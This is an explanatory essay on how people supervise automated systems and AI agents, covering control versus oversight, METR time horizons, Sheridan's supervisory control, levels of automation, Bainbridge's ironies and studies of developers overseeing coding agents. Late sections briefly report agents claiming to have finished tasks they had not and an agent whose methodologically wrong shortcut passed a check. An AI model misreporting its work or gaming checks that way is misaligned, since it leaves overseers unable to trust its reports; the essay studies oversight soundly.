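# Models of human supervision for capable but limited automated systems: herding, boundary setting and their rivals

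## What it means to supervise a capable but limited machine

Human supervision of an automated system is everything people do to direct, constrain, check and correct a machine that carries out most of its task without them. Pilots supervise flight guidance systems, nurses supervise infusion pumps, and software engineers increasingly supervise AI agents, programs that receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it. The machine often works faster than the supervisor could by hand, but it fails outside certain conditions, and the supervisor may have no good way to tell beforehand where those conditions end.

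Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), robotics and safety engineering have proposed several models of what the person should do about this. They disagree about how much the person should specify, how closely the person should watch, and whether it makes sense to command the machine at all. Comparing the models requires defining some terms first, because the two most common, "oversight" and "control", have no settled meaning.

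### Control and oversight

The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight", but Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that neither the Act nor its code of practice makes clear what would satisfy the requirement. After reviewing the literature on management and AI policy, they proposed distinguishing control from oversight, and they use "supervision" to cover both. Control is operational and aims to prevent failure, either before the machine runs or while it is running. A car's fuel injector is a pure example, because the pump works too quickly for anyone to watch and engineers must program its limits in advance. Oversight means detecting failures, repairing them and discouraging the next one, and it happens after the event or at the level of management and policy. A bank practises oversight when it spots a fraudulent transfer and reverses it, and so does a company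 that collects reports of near misses.

Timing does not always distinguish oversight from control. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release to find its faults, happens early, but Manheim and Homewood still count it as oversight because finding a fault prevents nothing until somebody changes the system. They conclude that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs control as well. The distinction also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A human inspector who throws out bad parts at the end of an automated production line oversees the system if it is defined as the line, but is one of its controls if it is defined as the whole factory. Manheim and Homewood accept that managers have to choose between these descriptions, and ask only that managers state which method of supervision they rely on and what it is for.

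Two further phrases describe the person's role. A person is "in the loop" when the machine cannot complete an action without them, as when an officer must approve each shot that a weapon fires. A person is "on the loop" when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop or correct it. Flight guidance works roughly this way. Crews may use the system only in specified weather and at specified altitudes and speeds, and they monitor it throughout. Supervision can be weak in either case, because someone in the loop may only tick a box and someone on the loop may be tired of alarms.

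Control and oversight are worth distinguishing because they have different preconditions. Control requires either limits that someone can state in advance or a person who can judge the situation on the spot. Oversight requires the ability to notice that something has gone wrong. Current AI agents make both difficult to some degree, because their limits are hard to state and their mistakes can look like successes.

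### Sixteen hours, or four

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes the best-known measure of AI agents' progress, the "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs an AI agent on the same set. It then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts a 50% and an 80% chance of success. Both describe the difficulty of a task in human hours, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

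In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the same model's 80% horizon was about 4 hours. A supervisor might therefore give it two days' work or only half a day's, depending on how often they can tolerate failure.

A supervisor may well want a success rate above 80%. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so the two figures are enough to estimate the rest of it. If we take them at face value, the odds of success on a task of *t* hours are 16 to *t*. That gives 16 to 1, or about 94%, on a one-hour task, and 99% only on tasks of under ten minutes. These estimates are too rough to rely on heavily. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could swing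 the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also recomputed the horizons on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that human time hardly predicts difficulty for an AI on tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, a range that includes the ten-minute figure.

The upper end is uncertain for a different reason. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The test can place a model only if some tasks are too hard for it, and few tasks in the set are still too hard for the best models. The problem had already appeared with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for that model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

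In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), Marcus objected to the excitement over the Mythos result because a 50% bar does not address reliable performance at all. METR responds to this kind of objection that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so horizons at stricter levels probably do too. That is a fair point about the trend, but someone deciding whether to check an agent's work needs to know its current horizon at the reliability the task requires.

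METR has since enlarged the test, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The update has more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress on some capabilities still looked exponential, but the models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

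Figures from inside the AI companies show the same unevenness in daily work. OpenAI estimated that by October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Within that average, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. Naam uses data like these to calculate 80% horizons of around 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. METR's horizons are hours long partly because it times people who are new to a project, and an insider might be as much as ten times faster. Naam thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. The companies also estimated their own success rates, so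 the horizons in minutes may not be exact.

### Competence limits

A system's competence limits define the range of conditions in which it performs reliably. For flight guidance, these limits are written in a manual. Task length is a poor way to define them for an AI agent. METR gives the example of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A "50% chance" of success therefore covers many tasks the agent can certainly do and many it certainly can't, and a supervisor can't tell them apart by how long they take people.

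In practice, "capable but limited" means that a machine may be excellent at some tasks but not others, and that the division between them may not be one a person would naturally draw.

Supervisors care about resilience as well as reliability. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under the conditions its designers planned for. Resilience is the capacity to keep working, adapt or recover when events exceed the plan. Suppose a driverless car completes 9,999 of every 10,000 trips in dry weather. That figure doesn't predict what will happen when heavy rain blinds its sensors. If an adult in the front seat can take the wheel, the car and the adult together have some resilience. Manheim and Homewood use a similar car to show how easily a change of use can remove that resilience, since nobody can take over if the only passengers are children. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions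 has the same weakness, because somebody has to notice that it has stopped, and a delivery car may have nobody inside. The machine is the same in all these cases, which suggests that resilience often belongs to the machine and the people around it together.

### What a model of supervision is for

A conceptual model, or metaphor, is a way of thinking about an unfamiliar relationship in terms of a familiar one. If the machine is a worker and the person is a foreman, then the foreman gives orders, the worker carries them out, and the foreman needs to know the job well enough to give sensible orders. Someone who thinks this way will probably also expect the worker to ask when an order makes no sense, which a human worker would usually do and a machine may not. The comparison saves a great deal of explanation, but people stop noticing where it doesn't hold.

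The main models start from different relationships between person and machine. In planning and instructing, which goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, the person decides what should happen and tells the machine before it begins. In watching and intervening, the machine runs and the person steps in when something looks wrong. In the horse-and-rider model, person and machine work on the same task, with the person tightening or loosening control. In herding, the person steers a group indirectly by using its members' own tendencies. In boundary setting, the person limits what the machine may do, or the conditions it works under, and leaves its behaviour within those limits open.

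In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a general case against reasoning about AI through metaphors. He uses metaphors himself as aids to intuition, but argues that people over-interpret them and that no single metaphor captures everything essential about AI. One of his examples is the "stochastic parrot", a name for language models that stresses their training to reproduce patterns in text. Barak says this describes the training accurately but still misleads. The largest version of GPT-3, an early language model, was only slightly better at predicting text than a version with about a thirteenth as many parameters, with a roughly 17.7% chance of guessing the next fragment rather than 14%. Someone who took the metaphor seriously would have expected the larger version to be only slightly more capable, but its accuracy on three-digit subtraction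 was 94.2%, against 9.2% for the smaller one.

Barak thinks human learning is a better guide to deep learning than statistics is, but he is equally critical of this comparison. It suggests that machines should gain a lot from training on easy material before hard material, and he had yet to see a convincing demonstration that they do.

Barak mainly criticizes claims about what AI *is*. Models of supervision make a more modest claim about how a person should direct a particular kind of machine. He allows statements of the form "these types of AI systems, used in this way, are like X", and most models of supervision can be put in that form with little loss. The danger he describes remains whenever someone assumes the machine shares a property of X that nobody has built into it. A rider can count on a horse's own reluctance to run into a wall, but a vehicle will avoid the wall only if an engineer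 has designed it to.

### Four questions to put to each model

The models' names can exaggerate their differences, so it is more useful to compare what the person does under each. The person might specify a full sequence of steps, a goal, a direction of travel or only a set of limits. The more they specify, the more they must know about the task in advance, and the less they can benefit from whatever the machine does better than they do.

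Supervision also depends on what the person can see, which may be every action the machine takes, a summary, or only the finished product. Seeing more helps only if the person can recognise a failure in what they see. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) describes research agents whose apparently complete assignments contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct. A person who receives only the finished assignment will have to check it to find those mistakes.

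A supervisor can act beforehand, by planning or setting limits; continuously, as a rider does; when trouble arises; or afterwards. If harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and respond, a model that depends on the person stepping in cannot work for that machine, however alert the person is.

The last question is what happens when a task exceeds the machine's competence. The machine might stop, hand the task back, continue in a cruder but safer way, or continue as before and get it wrong. A model of supervision can address the other three questions well and leave this one unanswered, particularly if it assumes that somebody will notice when the machine has reached that point.

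## Planning the work and instructing the machine

Thomas Sheridan of MIT worked out his model of supervision for machines that operate where people can't easily go, such as the seabed and the surface of the Moon. An operator on Earth who steered a distant robot arm by hand saw the result of each movement only after signals had travelled there and back, so the practical method was to move the arm a little, wait, and move it again. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan described a way around the delay, in which the operator would send instructions and a computer beside the arm would make the quick adjustments. This helped even without a delay, because the computer could react to a slipping object faster than the operator could.

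Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* compares supervising a machine to directing a human subordinate. The supervisor gives the machine goals, constraints on them, a plan, and instructions for what to do if certain things go wrong. The machine reports its progress and difficulties, and sends raw sensor data on request.

### Five stages and two loops

Sheridan called this human supervisory control and divided the supervisor's job into stages. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a version with five. In planning, the supervisor learns how the process works and what the machine can do, then settles the goal, the constraints and the general approach. In teaching, the supervisor turns the plan into commands the machine can execute. The supervisor then monitors the machine as it runs and, if necessary, intervenes by revising the instructions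 or taking over by hand. Finally, the supervisor learns from what happened in order to improve the next plan.

Two loops connect the stages. The inner loop runs from intervening back to teaching. The supervisor gives the machine revised instructions and starts monitoring again when it resumes. The outer loop starts once the machine has finished satisfactorily, and runs through learning to planning the next task.

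Suppose a developer at a clinic wants an AI agent to add text-message reminders to the booking system. She plans first. Patients should get a reminder the day before an appointment, nobody should get one at night or after opting out, and the agent should leave the billing code alone. She teaches the agent by writing a prompt that includes this plan, the files it may change and the tests it must pass. She then monitors its log and notices that it decides when it is night using the server's clock, which is several hours off the clinic's. She intervenes by telling it to use local time and lets it continue, which completes one pass through the inner loop. When the tests pass, she thinks about why the mistake happened. She hadn't considered that the agent might use a different clock, so she adds time zones to the list of things her plans should mention. This is the outer loop, which benefits the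 next feature more than the current one.

Sheridan's lists of functions vary a little. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, Sheridan (1984) listed six, because he counted discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate function. In a text published by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, he again listed six, this time including diagnosis of problems, and remarked that no single model covers them all.

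Sheridan's 1984 report also explains why planning can go wrong even when the supervisor feels sure of the plan. He measured a person's knowledge by how far it reduces uncertainty. Someone who is certain which of 16 equally likely states a system is in has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge, while someone who gives one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each has 2.5 bits. A person who is certain and wrong also scores 4, so Sheridan defined "calibration" separately, as the match between someone's beliefs and the truth, or between one model and another. One of his measures of mismatch becomes infinite if a person gives zero probability to something that can happen, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The developer's error about the clock was close to this kind, because she had left the possibility out rather than judging it unlikely.

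### Ten levels of automation

The five stages do not specify how much the machine decides for itself. In 1951, a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, made an early attempt to settle such questions by listing what people do better and what machines do better. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, replaced the two lists with a scale of ten levels. The wording below follows the later version that Cummings reprints in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (2014).

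| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
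| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone, ignoring the person |

The largest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the person does not respond, the machine does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. From level 7 upwards, the person can correct an action but cannot prevent it.

A single level of automation is too coarse a description of most systems. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed dividing a machine's work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and giving each part its own level. A coding agent might have a high level for acquisition, searching files and running tests without asking, but level 5 for action, needing approval before it changes a live database.

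Critics of the levels object that they describe how person and machine divide the tasks but not how each depends on the other. The 2009 landing of a US Airways jet on the Hudson River illustrates this dependence, though Cummings cites it for a slightly different purpose, to show the value of collaboration. The captain decided to ditch in the river instead of trying for a nearby airport, while the flight computers trimmed the aircraft, worked out the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch, which pilots find difficult to hold. One could give the decision a low level of automation and the flying a high one, but those levels would not show that the captain needed a stable glide to carry out his choice, or that the computers could not make that choice for him. A designer has to know what each side needs to see of the other's work, and what each must be able to change.

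Cummings replies that the levels were "never intended to be rigid design criteria". Most engineers have little training in how people work with complex systems, and the scale gave them a way to picture the possible designs and terms for discussing them. This is a reasonable defence of the scale as a vocabulary, but in making it Cummings concedes most of the objection, because an engineer who settles on level 6 still doesn't know whether the person can understand the proposal before the time to veto it runs out.

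Cummings came to prefer a different guide in her teaching, based on how much uncertainty a task involves. Computers do well at routine skills when they have reliable sensors, and people do well at judgments in unfamiliar conditions. Planning a route lies in between. Software finds the quickest road, but it can weigh only the variables its designers thought of, and it may have no data on an accident that has blocked that road. A person who knows about the accident needs a way to adjust the plan without writing a new one.

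### Calling a play

The human factors researchers Christopher Miller and Parasuraman proposed such a method in the 2000s. They took its name, "playbook", from American football. A team rehearses each play in advance, so a coach can convey a plan with many parts by calling its name and can still change a detail.

In the machine version, designers store each play as a task broken down into smaller tasks, with several ways of doing most of them. Someone supervising a few drones might only call a play for searching an area, or might also name the drones to use, draw the route for one of them and forbid a particular valley. The software fills in what the supervisor has left open, within the limits it has been given, and reports if the resulting plan can't work. The supervisor therefore sets the level of automation with each instruction, by specifying more or less, instead of designers fixing it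 once.

Specifying details takes the supervisor's time and attention, but leaving them open makes the machine's behaviour harder to predict. The method also requires somebody to have written the play beforehand, and the play's name must cover the same actions in the software as the supervisor expects. This is easier for searching an area, which drones do repeatedly in much the same way, than for a software project where each feature is partly new. Still, developers who use coding agents have built something similar. In the discussions that Park and colleagues collected, some developers describe calling a reusable planning routine by name, which makes the agent question them about a feature until the gaps in their description are filled.

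### What developers do with Sheridan's stages

In a September 2026 study, Park and colleagues examined whether Sheridan's stages still fit when a machine works out its own steps. They recruited 20 people who regularly used coding agents and had at least three years of professional or research experience, and kept 19 after one couldn't run their usual setup. The participants included backend developers, graduate students and a product manager, with 3 to 26 years of experience. Each brought a real task, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system or adding dialogue to characters in a game, and worked on it for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers then explained Sheridan's framework and asked each participant to draw a diagram of how they supervise, without having to follow his stages. They built a first framework from eight sessions and checked it against the other eleven,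 dropping one stage and adding one loop in the process.

The final version has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. Planning now includes the first round of teaching, because an agent can read the plain-language plan that the developer wrote for herself. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Teaching remains a separate stage only for corrections. Planning also has its own loop, in which developers revise the plan several times before the run, often using an agent's criticism of the draft.

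Sheridan's monitoring has split into watching the agent work, waiting for it to finish and reviewing the result. Some developers follow the agent's reasoning and commands as it works, but they also spend long periods on something else, such as planning another agent's task or watching YouTube, and they insisted that this waiting was different from monitoring. They treated checking the finished work as a separate stage, Review. The clinic's developer might therefore have been at lunch when her agent chose the wrong clock, and noticed the mistake only when she read the code or tried the feature.

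If the developer finds a fault during Review, they either prompt the agent again or fix the fault by hand, usually because that is quicker. After prompting the agent, the developer goes back to monitoring or waiting while it works, but a manual fix leads straight to another review. If monitoring reveals a fundamental problem, the developer stops the run and plans again. Learning, for Sheridan's supervisor, meant improving their own understanding, but these developers also record what they learn in instruction files and project documents that the agent will read next time.

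The participants had just seen Sheridan's framework, so it isn't surprising that their diagrams resembled it. The differences are more informative. But the sessions were too short to show how anyone supervises a project over several weeks.

Park and colleagues next applied the seven stages to discussions on three Reddit forums for developers. They began with 41,757 posts from May to August 2026, used an AI model to find those with the most material about supervision, and read 102 threads containing 12,912 comments. Developers worried about keeping an agent to what they had intended, about code that works but is badly written, and about losing track of how their own software operates. Many put extra effort into planning by specifying what the agent must not do, which files it could touch, and what would count as finished. Others had one agent review another's work, or turned a repeated correction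 into an automatic check. One developer explained that an automatic check has an advantage over written guidance because it is code that runs every time, while an agent may read guidance and then give it less weight as its context fills up.

Some developers said that a good plan let an agent run for days without interruption. The study can't establish whether that is typical, and it leaves to future experiments the question of whether more planning reduces later correction. Its counts suggest that planning replaces only some of the work. From the first 30 threads, the study collected 1,114 quotations about supervision, of which 366 concerned Review, 204 Plan and 73 Monitor. These counts measure what people discuss, in threads selected for having a lot to say about supervision, so they don't show how developers spend their time. But if planning had made checking unnecessary, developers would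 probably say less about it.

### Setting an agenda before the run

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue on philosophical grounds for a similar shift of effort. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, taking dozens of these actions an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of delegating the work, but if she only reviews overall patterns from time to time, she may discover a problem after it has done damage.

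Suppose the agent declines several meetings over a week. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on them, and the leader finds that her agent has been turning away people she has a duty to supervise. No single refusal would have alerted her, so the stage that fails, in Sheridan's terms, is monitoring. It was already the hardest stage to do well, and the National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs of this kind as combining great responsibility with very little to do. Baum and colleagues conclude that effective supervision must rely more on planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

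Before the agent starts, the leader should therefore give it what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. In it, she states the purposes of the work and which comes first if they conflict. She sets out what the agent may and may not do, and the broader considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as her duty to students or the confidentiality of unpublished papers. She also specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, for instance when it is unsure, when the stakes are high, or when its decisions start to show a worrying pattern. Baum and colleagues call this "anticipatory oversight", although much of it is control in the sense used earlier. They mean it to complement intervention during a run, and the agenda's rules about stopping determine when that intervention happens.

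### Goals that nobody can state in full

An agenda written beforehand seems to need a complete statement of what the supervisor wants, which supervisors usually lack. A developer in the study by Park and colleagues said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent". The agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the developer can see the guesses only at Review.

Baum and colleagues agree that nobody can write a complete agenda, however much effort they put in. Suppose the research leader allows her agent to turn down unsolicited requests from journalists. The permission is sensible until a request arrives from an old collaborator who is now writing as a journalist. That fact cancels the permission, and however carefully she drafted it, some other fact could cancel it in another case. Baum and colleagues therefore want the agenda to contain considerations that can outweigh one another, as well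 as fixed rules, and they expect it to change. The leader writes down what she can, lets the agent run, inspects what it did over many actions, and revises the agenda. She might realize only after seeing a week of the agent's refusals that she expected students to have priority.

This answers the objection for work that repeats and whose mistakes can be put right. The developers' work mostly meets both conditions, because code normally has no effect on users until someone releases it. A wrong guess at Review can be corrected with another prompt. The correspondence agent's messages take effect as soon as they are sent. If it forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the leader can improve the agenda for next time but can't recall the manuscript. She could approve every message before it goes out, but then she would no longer be delegating the work. She could hold only messages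 with attachments, but only if she had anticipated that attachments were a risk.

Rehearsal could expose some gaps earlier. For work in space, Sheridan suggested that the operator first send commands to a simulation, repeating this until satisfied with the result. Baum and colleagues similarly suggest testing a draft agenda on simulated or sandboxed runs. A simulation will show that students are losing their meetings only if it includes students who write at short notice, so designing it takes some of the same foresight as writing the plan.

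In the remaining cases, the agent has to recognise that the situation falls outside what the leader foresaw, and then either weigh her broader considerations sensibly or ask her. Baum and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that current systems are unreliable at this. Language models do well on moral problems presented as short, tidy cases, but struggle to pick out the morally relevant facts from many other details. And in a red-teaming study of working agents, some reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

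The developers' experience with automatic checks also shows that software can reliably enforce a rule such as "change only these files", because the rule can be stated exactly. An instruction such as "look after my students" is much harder to enforce, and an agent that merely reads it may give it too little weight. Yet the agenda relies on broad considerations of this kind, its least enforceable part, to cover the hard-to-foresee cases that the exact rules miss.

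Inspection works only if the leader has time to read the agent's record and can understand it. Baum and colleagues warn that a well-documented agenda with regular reviews can give an appearance of control while changing nothing. They think the technical conditions for their proposal are probably not met today. They conclude that if high-risk agents can't be supervised effectively without the proposal, organisations should delay using them until those conditions are met.

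## Watching the machine and stepping in

Even a good plan leaves some faults for the supervisor to catch while the machine is running. To catch one, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose the fault, decide what to do and act before it causes damage.

A weakness at any step limits how many accidents the operator can prevent. Suppose she notices 90% of faults, correctly diagnoses 90% of those, chooses the right response to 90% of the faults she has correctly diagnosed, and carries it out in time in 90% of those cases. She prevents 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the accidents. The steps also share the same limited time, and an emergency stop button shortens only the last one, carrying out the response. If a tank will overflow ten minutes after its outlet blocks, and she takes seven minutes to notice, she has three left to find the blockage, choose a response and close the inlet.

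### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied people who run industrial processes such as chemical plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including abnormal conditions that nobody could specify in advance. Automation also removes the routine work through which the operator used to learn the process and keep track of it.

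Supervisors first have trouble noticing that something is wrong. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on it for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Plants often made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller that keeps a tank's level steady will respond to a leak by opening the inlet wider, and the level won't drop until the inlet can't open any further.

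Diagnosis depends on knowing what the process has been doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring has to take over in an emergency without that preparation, and may have forgotten much of what they knew about the plant. Bainbridge considers classroom teaching a poor substitute for practice because this knowledge develops through use.

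Checking the computer's decisions is difficult for a different reason. The company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator can't check them as they happen and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. It is unclear why the company should trust human judgment to approve these decisions if it didn't trust human judgment to make them.

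Physical skills also fade. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner tends to overshoot in both directions. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

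She based her argument on other people's studies and did not test it herself. It has lasted well. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) used case studies from three fields to identify where the ironies persisted. Some of the software developers studied by Park and colleagues similarly worried that they would lose track of how their own programs worked once agents wrote most of the code.

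### Complacency

A supervisor may also stop checking because the machine is nearly always right, which researchers call automation complacency. It differs from the half-hour limit on attention because a complacent supervisor may be wide awake and busy with something else.

Complacency is partly a reasonable response to good performance. Suppose checking one piece of an agent's work takes five minutes. If one piece in ten is wrong, the supervisor finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of checking. If one in 500 is wrong, the supervisor finds one about every 42 hours. Few people would keep checking as carefully in the second case, and few employers would want to pay them to do so. But the rare mistake may be just as harmful, and the supervisor is less likely to catch it. Passi and Singh (2026) make the same point about AI agents in *The Oversight Fallacy*. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful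 automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

How well people supervise automation depends greatly on what they do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed research on cars that manage only their speed and distance and on cars that do most of the driving. With either kind, drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving by hand. Highly automated cars give drivers more opportunity to take up such tasks. Developers who watch YouTube while an agent works are in a similar position, although unreleased code rarely needs their immediate attention.

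### The lumberjack effect

If Bainbridge was right, more automation should help while the machine works and hurt when it fails. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did a larger share of a given task, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

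The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and again by each outcome, treating two systems as tied on an outcome unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments. "Situation awareness" here means a person's grasp of what the system is doing and is likely to do next.

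| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens named this pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. The benefit during normal operation is the clearest of the four results. The workload result is much less consistent, because two of the 12 experiments found that more automation greatly increased workload.

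Onnasch and colleagues also picked out six experiments in which automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlations in those experiments were stronger, at +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They advised keeping people involved in choosing actions wherever a return to manual control might matter. The −0.90 may be unreliable because it appears to average only two experiments, both by members of the same team. The other four didn't measure how people coped after a breakdown.

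### The objection from the control room

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubted that these results apply to skilled people doing complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and some of those participants were not experts in the task. One of the four, an experiment with air traffic controllers, found no effect on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis.

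Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported an experiment in which licensed operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole control room, with different degrees of computer assistance. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness and made no difference to their workload or to how well they dealt with a failure.

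*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), a set of slides from a talk, describes further studies with similar findings. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, and they worked alone and didn't have to use the automated procedures. In another, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers searched the records for moments when operators had lost track of the process, and experts narrowed the candidates to 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these and concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

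Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the main experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve failed to close, but the computer that guided the crews through their procedures kept working and could have helped them deal with the valve.

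They also objected that awareness was measured by asking operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. With only eight crews, the experiment might have missed a real difference in how the crews handled the failure. It also had no measure of routine performance to compare with that result.

The operators' own ratings also complicate Jamieson and Skraaning's case. As automation increased, crews reported more of the kind of trouble that the lumberjack effect predicts, and the 2018 slides, which appear to describe the same experiment, list this result as support for the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed. They defended the awareness measure by saying that it had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory.

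The disagreement is largely about what counts as a failure of automation. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) presents three aviation incidents as evidence against a narrow definition. A broad definition makes sense for designing a control room, where the plant can fail while the aid keeps working, or both can fail together. But an experiment in which only the valve fails can't measure how well a crew would manage without the aid. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., doesn't measure this either. It found that in another complex control setting, more automation reduced workload even during disruption, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

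The meta-analysis therefore gives reasonable evidence of a trade-off in fairly simple laboratory tasks, but the size of that trade-off among experienced crews remains uncertain. A developer supervising an AI agent has expertise, as the crews do, but the fault is usually in the agent's own work, as in the failures that Wickens and colleagues have in mind. Neither side's experiments settle Bainbridge's worry that people lose skill over years.

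### Checking agents in a fly laboratory

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh studied how biologists and computer scientists in a computational biology laboratory supervised AI agents. The scientists were testing how well coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, could do ordinary laboratory tasks. They ran the agents under set conditions and examined the results, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching the agents continuously.

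Passi and Singh drew on this work and earlier research to identify four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what the agent can do and how it fails, observation of what it does, control over what it may do, and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three. For example, a pause button is little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that the builders of the agents they observed put most effort into intervention and some into control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done.

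Oversight can be divided into auditing afterwards, monitoring live, and steering, which means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it runs. One laboratory task shows why an audit has to check the agent's method as well as its answer. The agent had recordings of fruit flies exposed to a small light and had to compare their speed with the light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used the data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

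This kind of audit takes time. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which the agents exchanged 90 messages while answering a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log ran to 7,230 words. An agent's own explanation of its work would be shorter, but it may be incomplete or wrong.

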